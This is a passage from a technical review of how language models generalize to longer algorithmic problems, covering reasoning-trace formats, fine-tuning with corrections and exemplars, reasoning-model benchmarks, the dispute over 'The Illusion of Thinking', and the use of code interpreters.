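For multiplication, the trace first lists the product of one factor and each digit of the other, then adds these products one at a time. For 37 × 925, it lists 185, 74 and 333, and then the running totals 185, 925 and 34,225. Dziri and colleagues' exemplars added all the partial products in one line. After training on factors of up to 10 digits, Cho and colleagues' model scored at least 78.5% on multiplications of up to 20 by 15 digits. Without the trace, their models failed even on the sizes they were trained on.

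Whoever assigns the position numbers has to know which tokens belong together. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on intuition to design the traces and numbering, and that the method does not apply when a task's structure is unknown.

### Traces with the same step at every size

A trace can also be written so that the model can find what it needs without special position numbers. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, based their format on the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each line of a Turing Program is a copy of the previous line with a small edit. For 182 + 376, it looks like this:

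```
182+376
18c+37g  (0,8)
1i+3h    (1,58)
b+d      (0,558)
558
```

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column being added. In the second line, c and g are 2 and 6, which add up to 8, so the brackets contain a carry of 0 and the result so far, 8. The third line drops that column and marks the next one. There, i and h are 8 and 7, which add up to 15, so the carry is 1 and the result so far is 58.

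On every line, the model copies the remaining digits, adds the marked pair and the carry, and puts one new digit at the front of the result. Only the copying gets longer as the numbers grow. A transformer can copy a long string without counting positions by finding where the last few tokens occurred earlier and writing the token that followed them.

Hou and colleagues chose a position encoding, Hard-ALiBi, that suits this kind of copying. A transformer layer has several attention heads, which each select earlier tokens to use. In the addition model, 6 of the 16 heads could use only the nearest one to six tokens, and the other 10 could use the whole context but had no information about position.

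Hou and colleagues also prove that this kind of copying can, in principle, simulate a Turing machine for a number of steps exponential in n, as long as no run of n tokens occurs twice and the machine uses no more tape than its input occupies. The proof uses a programming language designed to describe what transformers can compute. Long runs rarely repeat in random numbers, but a number such as 7777777777 would violate the condition against repeats.

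The algorithmic prompt of Zhou, Nova and colleagues relied on similar copying, which was also its main source of errors. Hou and colleagues trained a model on numbers of up to 50 digits, and it then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. A 100-digit sum takes roughly 16,000 tokens in this format, so the model made an error that ruined the answer about once every 800,000 tokens. The drawback is that doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the length of the trace.

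Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, keep the model from seeing the older steps at all. In their inductive scratchpad, each state depends only on the question and the state before it. During training, they hide the older states and restart the position numbering at each new one, so the twentieth state looks the same to the model as the second. At test time, a program can delete the older states. The string 0 1 1 0 1, with random gaps between its bits, gives this trace:

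```
input    _ 0 1 _ 1 _ 0 1
trace    [1]0,0   [2]1,1   [4]1,0   [6]0,0   [7]1,1   [8]_,1
```

Each state gives the position of a bit (counting from 0), the bit itself and the parity so far. The third state, [4]1,0, records that position 4 contains a 1, which changes the parity to 0. The model needs only this parity and the next bit after position 4 to write the next state. The last state points past the end of the input and repeats the final parity, 1 for odd.

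The model had a separate learned encoding for each of 60 input positions. The gaps prepare it for longer strings by spreading even short strings across all of those positions.

Abbe and colleagues also tested whether hiding old states helps with longer traces when the input stays the same size. They used graphs of 24 nodes arranged in rings, and the model had to follow a ring to determine whether two nodes were connected, which took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. With an ordinary trace, the model solved the training problems perfectly but failed the test, while with the inductive scratchpad it generalized to 12 steps. Since the graphs were no larger in the test, the ordinary trace failed because of the extra steps.

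The next table gives the main results for both formats.

| Format and task | Largest trained size | Tested size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Program, addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Turing Program, multiplication by a 3-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Turing Program, gradient descent | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95%, allowing small rounding errors |
| Inductive scratchpad, parity | 30 bits | 50 bits | Over 80% in the median run |
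| Inductive scratchpad, addition with gaps | 10 digits | 18 digits | Shown as curves |
| Inductive scratchpad, addition with shifts | 4 digits | 26 digits | Shown as curves |

The version with shifts extends accuracy the furthest, to more than six times the trained length. It places random characters before each number, as in fs$46 + ih$98, and moves the last character of each number to the front after every step. The next two digits to add are then always at the ends of the two numbers, so the model never has to locate them. However, this method requires an unnatural input format.

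Results in both studies varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Some of Abbe and colleagues' parity runs reached 55 bits, but others did not. Hou and colleagues say that some of their models performed worse on instances only slightly larger than those in training.

To test whether Turing Programs would work for any algorithm, Hou and colleagues generated ten random Turing machines and trained a model on each. The models predicted the next state almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training, so they could find and edit the right symbol on a longer tape. Each test covered a single step from a correct state, so the result measures step accuracy, not how many steps the models could run before making an error.

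### Moving these methods to pretrained models

The models trained in these three studies had between 10 million and 150 million parameters. Each was trained from scratch on one task, with every digit as a separate token. None of the studies applied its training method to a pretrained language model.

Position coupling would probably be the hardest of the methods to transfer to a pretrained model. Such a model has learned to use its existing position encoding on all kinds of text, and a new numbering could disrupt that. A program would also have to recognise each task to assign the right position numbers.

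Turing Programs are ordinary text, so anyone can fine-tune a pretrained model on them. But part of their success came from the Hard-ALiBi position encoding. Models trained on the same traces with other position encodings generalized less well, so the format alone may not be enough.

The inductive scratchpad needs only two special tokens and a rule about which text the model can attend to. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on many tasks in this format might learn to use the format on new tasks, but they leave this to future work. Deleting old steps can also help without training, as it did with the addition prompt of Zhou, Nova and colleagues.

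### When correct earlier steps hide the hard one

In ordinary trace fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. This works well for parity, where every entry is about equally easy, but it can fail when one step is much harder than the rest. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) explains this failure using a simple graph search, in which several paths lead out from one node and the model must write the path that ends at a given target.

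```
paths       1 4 7 6     1 2 9 3     1 5 8 0
question    from 1 to 3
answer      1 2 9 3
```

The model sees only the edges in random order, such as 9→3, 1→5 and 4→7. Its only real decision is which node to visit after 1. To choose 2, it has to work backwards from 3 to 9 to 2. But once training supplies the correct 2, the model can predict 9 by looking up the edge that starts at 2, and then 3 by looking up the edge that starts at 9. Most of the training signal comes from this lookup, since only one token in each answer requires the search. Models trained this way choose the node after 1 at random, so with five paths they are right a fifth of the time.

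Bachmann and Nagarajan, who introduced the task in 2024, took the failure as a sign that next-token training may be inadequate for teaching models to plan. Frydenlund shows that small changes to this training make the task learnable. One change is to hide some of the correct earlier tokens or replace them with random ones. If the 2 is hidden, the model can't look up its edge and has to find 9 by working back one step from 3. That step is the first part of the search it needs to choose the 2, so hiding tokens splits one hard problem into a series of easier ones.

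Hiding tokens has so far worked only on a small scale. Frydenlund trained tiny transformers from scratch on graphs with two to five paths, and the method helped less as the paths became longer or more numerous. In most of the experiments, the training and test graphs were the same size, so the results explain why a model may fail to learn a search at that size, but not how it could generalize to larger graphs.

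Frydenlund cites work by Saparov and colleagues (2025), who found that transformers had more trouble learning to search as graphs grew, even when they wrote out a depth-first search to spread the hard step over several easy tokens.

### Training on failed attempts and corrections

A training set of perfect solutions doesn't show a model how to recover from a mistake. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) added mistakes and corrections to the training data of pretrained Qwen3 models.

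The researchers first fine-tuned a model on correct solutions. The model then generated completions for partial solutions, while a program checked each step. Successful completions became new training examples. For each failed completion, the researchers created an example that trained the model to write a backtrack command with the number of the last good step. When the model uses this command at test time, the software removes everything after the numbered step and inserts a short note about what went wrong, so that the model is less likely to repeat the mistake.

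Tests of the method used a model with 4 billion parameters and Blocksworld problems with 3 to 12 blocks. The 3,035 training problems had solutions of up to 16 actions, and the 2,740 test problems had solutions of up to 42 actions.

| Training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Correct solutions only | 29.4% |
| Correct solutions, failed attempts and corrections | 50.4% |

The gain in these results is 21 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 13. The test set went beyond the training range only in the number of actions, because the training problems also had up to 12 blocks. About half of the test problems probably had solutions of 16 actions or fewer, judging by the mix of lengths before the researchers removed the longer problems from the training set. The averages therefore combine in-range and out-of-range accuracy. Both models solved fewer problems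 as the solutions got longer, but the one trained with corrections stayed ahead across the range of lengths.

Backtracking explains only a small part of the gain. About a quarter of the test problems were solved only by the model trained with corrections, and it backtracked in little more than 11% of those successes. The additional practice apparently improved its forward steps, and this may have mattered more than learning to recover from mistakes. Backtracking was more important on the hardest problems. It contributed to about half of the successes on problems that needed 28 actions, but there were few of these.

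A search task in which mistakes are unavoidable gives clearer evidence of recovery from them. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had to find a path through a graph while seeing only the exits from its current node, so it could discover a dead end only by entering it. The model solved 3.8% of these problems after training on correct paths alone, and 76.5% when the training included failures and corrections.

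### Raising the difficulty during training

Beresnev and colleagues also make the model's task harder as training goes on. At first, the model is given every step of a solution except the last. In later rounds it is given fewer steps, until it has to produce the whole solution from the problem alone.

An experiment on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles suggests that training in rounds helps beyond the data it produces. Beresnev and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model in one go on all the data from the rounds. This copy solved 69% to 74% of puzzles, depending on how the attempts had been generated. The models trained in rounds solved 81% to 82%, and one trained only on correct solutions solved 65%. The researchers compared their method only with other supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show how it would compare with reinforcement learning.

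Abbe and colleagues tested whether training on smaller graphs helps small transformers solve the ring problem without a reasoning trace. When every training graph had 14 nodes, a 10-million-parameter model had learned nothing useful after 100,000 training steps. When the training graphs ranged from 4 to 14 nodes, the model began to improve on 14-node graphs within 30,000 steps. It reached high accuracy slightly faster when training started with the smallest graphs and gradually added larger ones. Dropping the smaller graphs as training progressed was faster still, but the model then forgot how to solve them.

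In both studies, increasing the difficulty during training helped models learn problems of the sizes they were trained on. Beresnev and colleagues' model generated its own attempts, but only on training problems whose known solutions had at most 16 actions. Neither study had a model create training data for instances larger than those the researchers supplied. Most algorithmic tasks don't require this, because a program can produce the traces for larger instances.

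### Exemplars during fine-tuning

Anil and colleagues got the best results on the coin-flip version of parity by including exemplars in the prompt during both fine-tuning and testing. Two 2026 studies look at how such training changes a model's use of its context, mostly on non-algorithmic tasks.

*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, database queries and converting sentences into a formal representation. Each training item came with up to five solved examples, and the researchers varied how they chose these examples.

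| Examples in the training prompts | Effect on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Gains little from a closely related example at test time |
| Most similar to the question | Does worse when no similar example is available, and copies more from the context |
| A mixture | Does well with both related and unrelated examples |

When the training examples were random, the models gradually lost the ability to use examples. Given a closely related example at test time, they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples in the prompt. When all the examples were similar to the question, the models learned less of the task. The mixed training set included prompts with only random examples, prompts with only similar ones, and prompts with one similar example among random ones, so the model had to judge which examples were relevant.

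These results may not carry over directly to algorithmic tasks, because any two worked additions follow the same procedure, whereas two random sentences may have nothing useful in common. Instance size may be the closest equivalent of similarity, since a short exemplar shows the procedure, while one the same size as the question also shows how long the trace should be. One could test this by fine-tuning the same model with exemplars that are always shorter than the question, always the same size, or a mixture, and then measuring accuracy on larger instances.

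Fine-tuning with helpful context can also make a model depend on that context. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in subjects such as law and economics. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all were from the same subject as the question. Models trained with more documents from the question's subject did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer.

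Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. If the context already contains the information a model needs, the model can reduce its error without storing that information in its weights. They also trained small transformers from scratch with demonstrations of tasks such as a Caesar cipher and arithmetic modulo 10. They conclude that models come to depend on the context when using it is simpler than learning the rule.

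A model fine-tuned with exemplars may therefore need them at test time too, and an error in an exemplar could do more harm than before fine-tuning. Leaving the exemplars out of some training prompts might reduce this dependence. Malu and colleagues did this by varying the number of exemplars from zero to five, but they did not measure its effect separately.

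## Models trained to reason at length, and models that run code

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It writes a chain of thought without exemplars, so the prompt can just state the task. Accuracy still tends to fall as instances grow, although newer models handle much larger instances than older ones. A model that can run code avoids much of the difficulty, because an interpreter carries out the steps.

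### Training on checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, describes how to train such a model with reinforcement learning, which makes successful outputs more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. The researchers gave a pretrained model questions without worked solutions and prompted it only to give some reasoning followed by an answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for the right format. The program checked mathematics against a known answer and code by running tests.

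How strongly training encourages an attempt depends on its reward relative to the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer. If a right answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore needs to train on problems it can already solve some of the time, and it would learn little from instances that are far too hard for it.

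During this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The researchers think the pretrained model already had much of this ability because its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code. They made the responses of the released model, DeepSeek-R1, more readable by adding some example reasoning and further stages of training.

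In the older comparisons, exemplars prompted the model to write steps and showed it which steps to write. A reasoning model writes steps without exemplars, and for familiar tasks it can also work out which steps to use. This is probably why GPT-5 could solve parity at 128 bits in the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, where the examples contained no intermediate steps. But reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, just as fine-tuning does, so comparing a prompted reasoning model with a small fine-tuned one means comparing broad training with narrow training.

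### Whether exemplars still help

DeepSeek's researchers found that few-shot prompting consistently made DeepSeek-R1 less accurate. They recommend describing the problem and the output format instead, but give no figures with this advice.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, measured the effect of exemplars on GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. They used instruction-tuned models such as Qwen2.5-72B, which have probably seen many worked solutions in training, though they are not reasoning models in DeepSeek's sense. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In most cases, adding eight exemplars left accuracy about the same or lowered it, whichever of several selection methods the researchers used. Varying the number of exemplars rarely raised accuracy, and then only by around 0.2 percentage points.

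A gain that small could easily be due to chance. On the 1,319 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B failed 91 both with and without exemplars, 92 only without them, and 91 only with them. Adding exemplars therefore changed the result on 183 problems but changed the number solved by only one. With this much variation, a difference of less than about 2 points may be noise.

The scoring method had made exemplars look more useful than they were. Common test software took the last number in a response as the answer, although the instructions were to put the answer in a box. Models learned from the exemplars a format that the software could read. When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed number instead, prompting without exemplars did best on GSM8K.

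They also replaced half of the text in the exemplars with "XXX", which made little difference in most settings. By contrast, Codex almost completely failed at addition when Zhou, Nova and colleagues put an error in every column of their exemplars. The newer models could already solve school mathematics without using the exemplars, whereas Codex relied on the procedure in its prompt. Weaker or older models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, still did significantly better with exemplars.

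These results are for familiar kinds of mathematics. A model can't already know a newly invented procedure or an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, so the prompt still has to supply it through exemplars or a written description. Exemplars may also clarify a step that is hard to describe, as in Sprague and colleagues' job-assignment task.

### Accuracy by size on newly generated problems

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 algorithmic tasks, in three suites of increasing difficulty. A program generates the problems, and any valid solution counts as correct. The benchmark leaves out instances whose solutions would exceed a model's output limit.

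On some tasks, accuracy dropped sharply as instances grew. Models solved 80–90% of 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles but fewer than 10% of 9 × 9 ones. Because the grid grows from 16 cells to 81, these results don't show whether the decline is sudden or gradual. Most open models could solve the Towers of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed completely with six or more.

Other tasks were less sensitive to size. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, dropped only from 100% to 77% accuracy at colouring graphs as the graphs grew from 12 to 40 nodes. On puzzles where letters stand for digits in a sum, its accuracy rose from 78% to 90% as the words got longer. Longer words may help because each extra column rules out some wrong digits.

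Srivastava and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have only a small advantage, and cite a gain of 2 points for the "thinking" version of Qwen3-4B. But the version they compared it with averaged more tokens per answer (6,851 against 4,453), so it was probably reasoning at length too. Their results for Microsoft's Phi models suggest a larger benefit. Phi-4-mini averaged 31.8% and its reasoning version 49.8%, while the larger Phi-4 averaged 48.5% and its reasoning version 56.6%. The reasoning versions wrote roughly eight to ten times as many tokens.

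Training on mathematics didn't reliably improve accuracy on these tasks. The table compares general Qwen2.5 models with versions specialised for mathematics.

| Model size | Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | General | 43.3% | 12.2% | 3.2% | 19.6% |
| | Mathematics | 51.2% | 28.2% | 3.5% | 27.6% |
| 7 billion | General | 61.6% | 30.3% | 16.4% | 36.1% |
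| | Mathematics | 60.4% | 26.4% | 8.0% | 31.6% |
| 72 billion | General | 80.5% | 46.2% | 33.4% | 53.4% |
| | Mathematics | 77.5% | 55.4% | 12.6% | 48.5% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that mathematical fine-tuning reduces algorithmic accuracy. That holds for the averages of the two larger models, but the smallest model improved by 8 points. The largest losses were in the hard suite, which includes Sudoku and the Towers of Hanoi. Formatting explains only a little of these losses. The 72-billion-parameter mathematics model used a required answer format for 78% of hard problems, while the general model did so almost always. If the mathematics model had solved the problems with badly formatted answers at the same rate as the rest, it would still have scored only about 16%.

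### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size: the Towers of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocksworld and River Crossing. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The paper compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested o3-mini. Models had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens in most tests.

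On small puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models' accuracy and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero on large ones. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were usually well below their output limit. Claude with reasoning solved nearly all Hanoi puzzles with 5 disks, which take 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11.

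Accuracy on the Towers of Hanoi collapsed at about the same instance size whether or not the prompt included the solution algorithm. Panda and colleagues later found the same kind of failure on fully specified arithmetic procedures.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. It makes three main objections:

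- A complete list of Hanoi moves takes about 10 tokens per move, so 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. Models also sometimes cut a list short and stated that they were doing so to save space.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the researchers had counted these puzzles as failures.
- The Blocksworld prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than a valid one, although the scoring accepted any valid solution.

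In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that accuracy had already collapsed at smaller sizes in both puzzles. At 8 disks, the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, in case unlucky tokens had caused the errors, but its accuracy still collapsed.

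The objections are right about the largest puzzles but don't explain the failures on smaller ones. A constant error rate can't easily explain the Hanoi results either. A model that solved 96% of 5-disk puzzles and made errors at a constant rate per move would solve about 70% of 8-disk puzzles, so moves must have become less reliable in longer solutions. Yet single moves are not too hard for language models, since Meyerson and colleagues' system solved a 20-disk puzzle by asking for one move at a time and voting on the answers. The collapse is therefore good evidence that these models could not reliably write out a long solution in one go, but weak evidence that they did not understand the puzzle.

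### Results with newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They report high accuracy on small instances and abrupt declines, often of more than 50%, on larger ones. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. They define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply, but even a gradual decline has a steepest point. They expect the accuracy of true algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually. On the Towers of Hanoi, though, the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so even a small constant error rate per move can make accuracy fall abruptly from one size to the next.

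Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) show how far the limit has moved in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, whose results include models from 2026. They generated new problems of eight kinds and checked every plan with a program. The 45 Blocksworld problems had from 5 to 477 blocks, compared with at most 20 in *Chain of Thoughtlessness*. The models could not use tools and had one attempt per problem. A second test replaced all meaningful names in the problems with random strings. The table gives the number of Blocksworld problems solved, with a specialised planning program for comparison.

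| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 29 | 29 |

Across all eight kinds of problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 and Scorpion Maidu 234. That lead of 3 percentage points is within sampling error if the two results are independent, so they appear about equal. The models also wrote very long correct plans, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for an elevator problem.

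The prompts contained two problems with finished plans, both from domains other than Blocksworld. Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement. Stechly and colleagues had to spell out this procedure for GPT-4. Gemini also recognised Blocksworld from the structure of the problem when all the names were random, so its success doesn't show that it could plan equally well in a completely unfamiliar domain.

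Corrêa and colleagues report totals for each kind of problem, which show that the models can solve some very large instances but not how accuracy changes with size. Scores have risen quickly between model generations, so the sizes at which models failed in 2025 are a poor guide to where current ones fail.

### Letting an interpreter run the steps

With an interpreter, the model writes a program and a computer runs it. The Towers of Hanoi show why this helps with large instances. A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves, but this five-line program can print the solution for any number of disks:

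```
def hanoi(n, source, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, target, spare)
        print("move disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, source, target)
```

A model that writes a program to solve a puzzle has to get the program right only once, so the number of moves no longer affects its chance of an error. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that would solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but ran only a few trials and gives no exact accuracy figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that using one doesn't test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. This objection matters for research on reasoning, but not for someone who only needs the solution.

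Size can still matter when the instance itself is long. To compute the parity of 5,000 bits, a model has to copy the bits into its program without a mistake, unless the program can read them from a file.

*Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning* (McLeish, Schwarzschild and Goldstein, 2024), an early test of code execution, gave GPT-4 an interpreter and problems from the thirty CLRS algorithms. The prompts named or briefly described the algorithm and included no exemplars. On larger test instances, GPT-4 beat neural networks built and trained for these tasks on 24 of the 30 algorithms. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because the researchers left out cases where it asked a question or OpenAI's system failed. Standard code for all thirty algorithms was also probably in its training data. Even so, GPT-4's results contrast with those of the model trained on CLRS-Text traces, which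 barely generalized beyond its training sizes.

*BeyondBench* has a more recent comparison of the same models with and without code execution.

| Model | Easy: without / with code | Medium: without / with code | Hard: without / with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.4% / 95.8% | 61.6% / 76.4% | 50.3% / 67.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.7% / 94.8% | 64.4% / 74.2% | 41.4% / 62.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.3% / 71.8% | 33.6% / 52.7% | 22.3% / 48.7% |
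| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4% / 88.2% | 58.7% / 68.8% | 42.1% / 56.4% |

All four models improved most on the hard suite, where problems tend to need the most steps or search. With code, GPT-5-nano scored nearly as high as GPT-5 did without it. But even with code, GPT-5 failed about a third of the hard problems.

A model can also describe the problem in a formal language and leave the search to a planning program. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests this on four sets of planning problems. The method raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%, and the model's results varied much less between sets. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the planning program. When a model already solves nearly all the problems in a test directly, outside help can't raise its score much, though it might still help on larger problems.

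### Errors that remain with code

A program gives the wrong answer if the model misreads the problem. Some CLRS tasks require the algorithm to visit the lowest-numbered node first when there is a choice. When McLeish and colleagues included this rule in the prompt, GPT-4 sometimes also applied it to the queue in breadth-first search, which changed the result. An exemplar that shows the rule in use could help even a model that knows the algorithm.

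GPT-4 also sometimes used a different algorithm from the one the prompt asked for. It solved a scheduling task this way, and the benchmark marked its answer wrong. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the user wants a particular procedure or just a good schedule. Other errors came from the tools, such as an interpreter that would not run or a file the model could not find.

Weaker models have more trouble using tools. Srivastava and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B used them successfully 41.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for GPT-5. A small model may therefore gain little from an interpreter, even when the program it needs is simple.

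Some tasks have steps that require judgement. A program can sort 100 invoices by amount, but sorting 100 complaints by seriousness requires deciding which of two complaints is worse. Merge sort needs up to 573 such comparisons. The interpreter can keep the list in order and choose the next pair, but if a language model makes the comparisons, its errors can still accumulate.

### When a small fine-tuned model is still worthwhile

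Fine-tuning can still give excellent results when the problem sizes are known in advance. The model in *Planning with Transformers* trained on 500 random Blocksworld problems at each size from 5 to 40 blocks. It then solved all 1,800 test problems, 50 at each size. The test sizes were all in the training range, so the result doesn't show how the model would do with more than 40 blocks.

Accuracy after fine-tuning depends heavily on the task. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports on T5, a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on several puzzles. On Blocksworld, it solved 97% of validation problems and 81% of larger ones (84% at 8 and 9 blocks, 75% at 10). On the Towers of Hanoi, it solved only the one-disk puzzle, one of nine in the validation set. *BeyondBench* also reports on five models fine-tuned on 66,000 of its problems. Their accuracy on new instances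 rose by 27–38% on the easy and medium suites but by only 10–15% on the hard one.

Cost is one reason to accept these limits. Suppose training a small model costs $500 and each query then costs $0.001, compared with $0.05 for a large reasoning model. Training pays for itself after about 10,200 queries. These prices are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out data preparation. But if an exact program can do the whole task, running it is usually cheaper than using either model. Corrêa and colleagues ran their planning programs on a single processor core and typically solved problems within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

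A small fine-tuned model makes more sense when the output must follow a fixed format and a program can't easily read the input, for example because it is free text. It is also an option when the model must run without an interpreter, such as on a device that blocks generated code for security reasons.

Fine-tuning and tools can also be combined. Small recurrent models process text with a memory of fixed size, and *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes training them to use an external memory. On a task of working through a graph of logical operations, the trained models generalized to graphs of 1,000 nodes. They generalized much less on the Towers of Hanoi, where they still had to write out every move.
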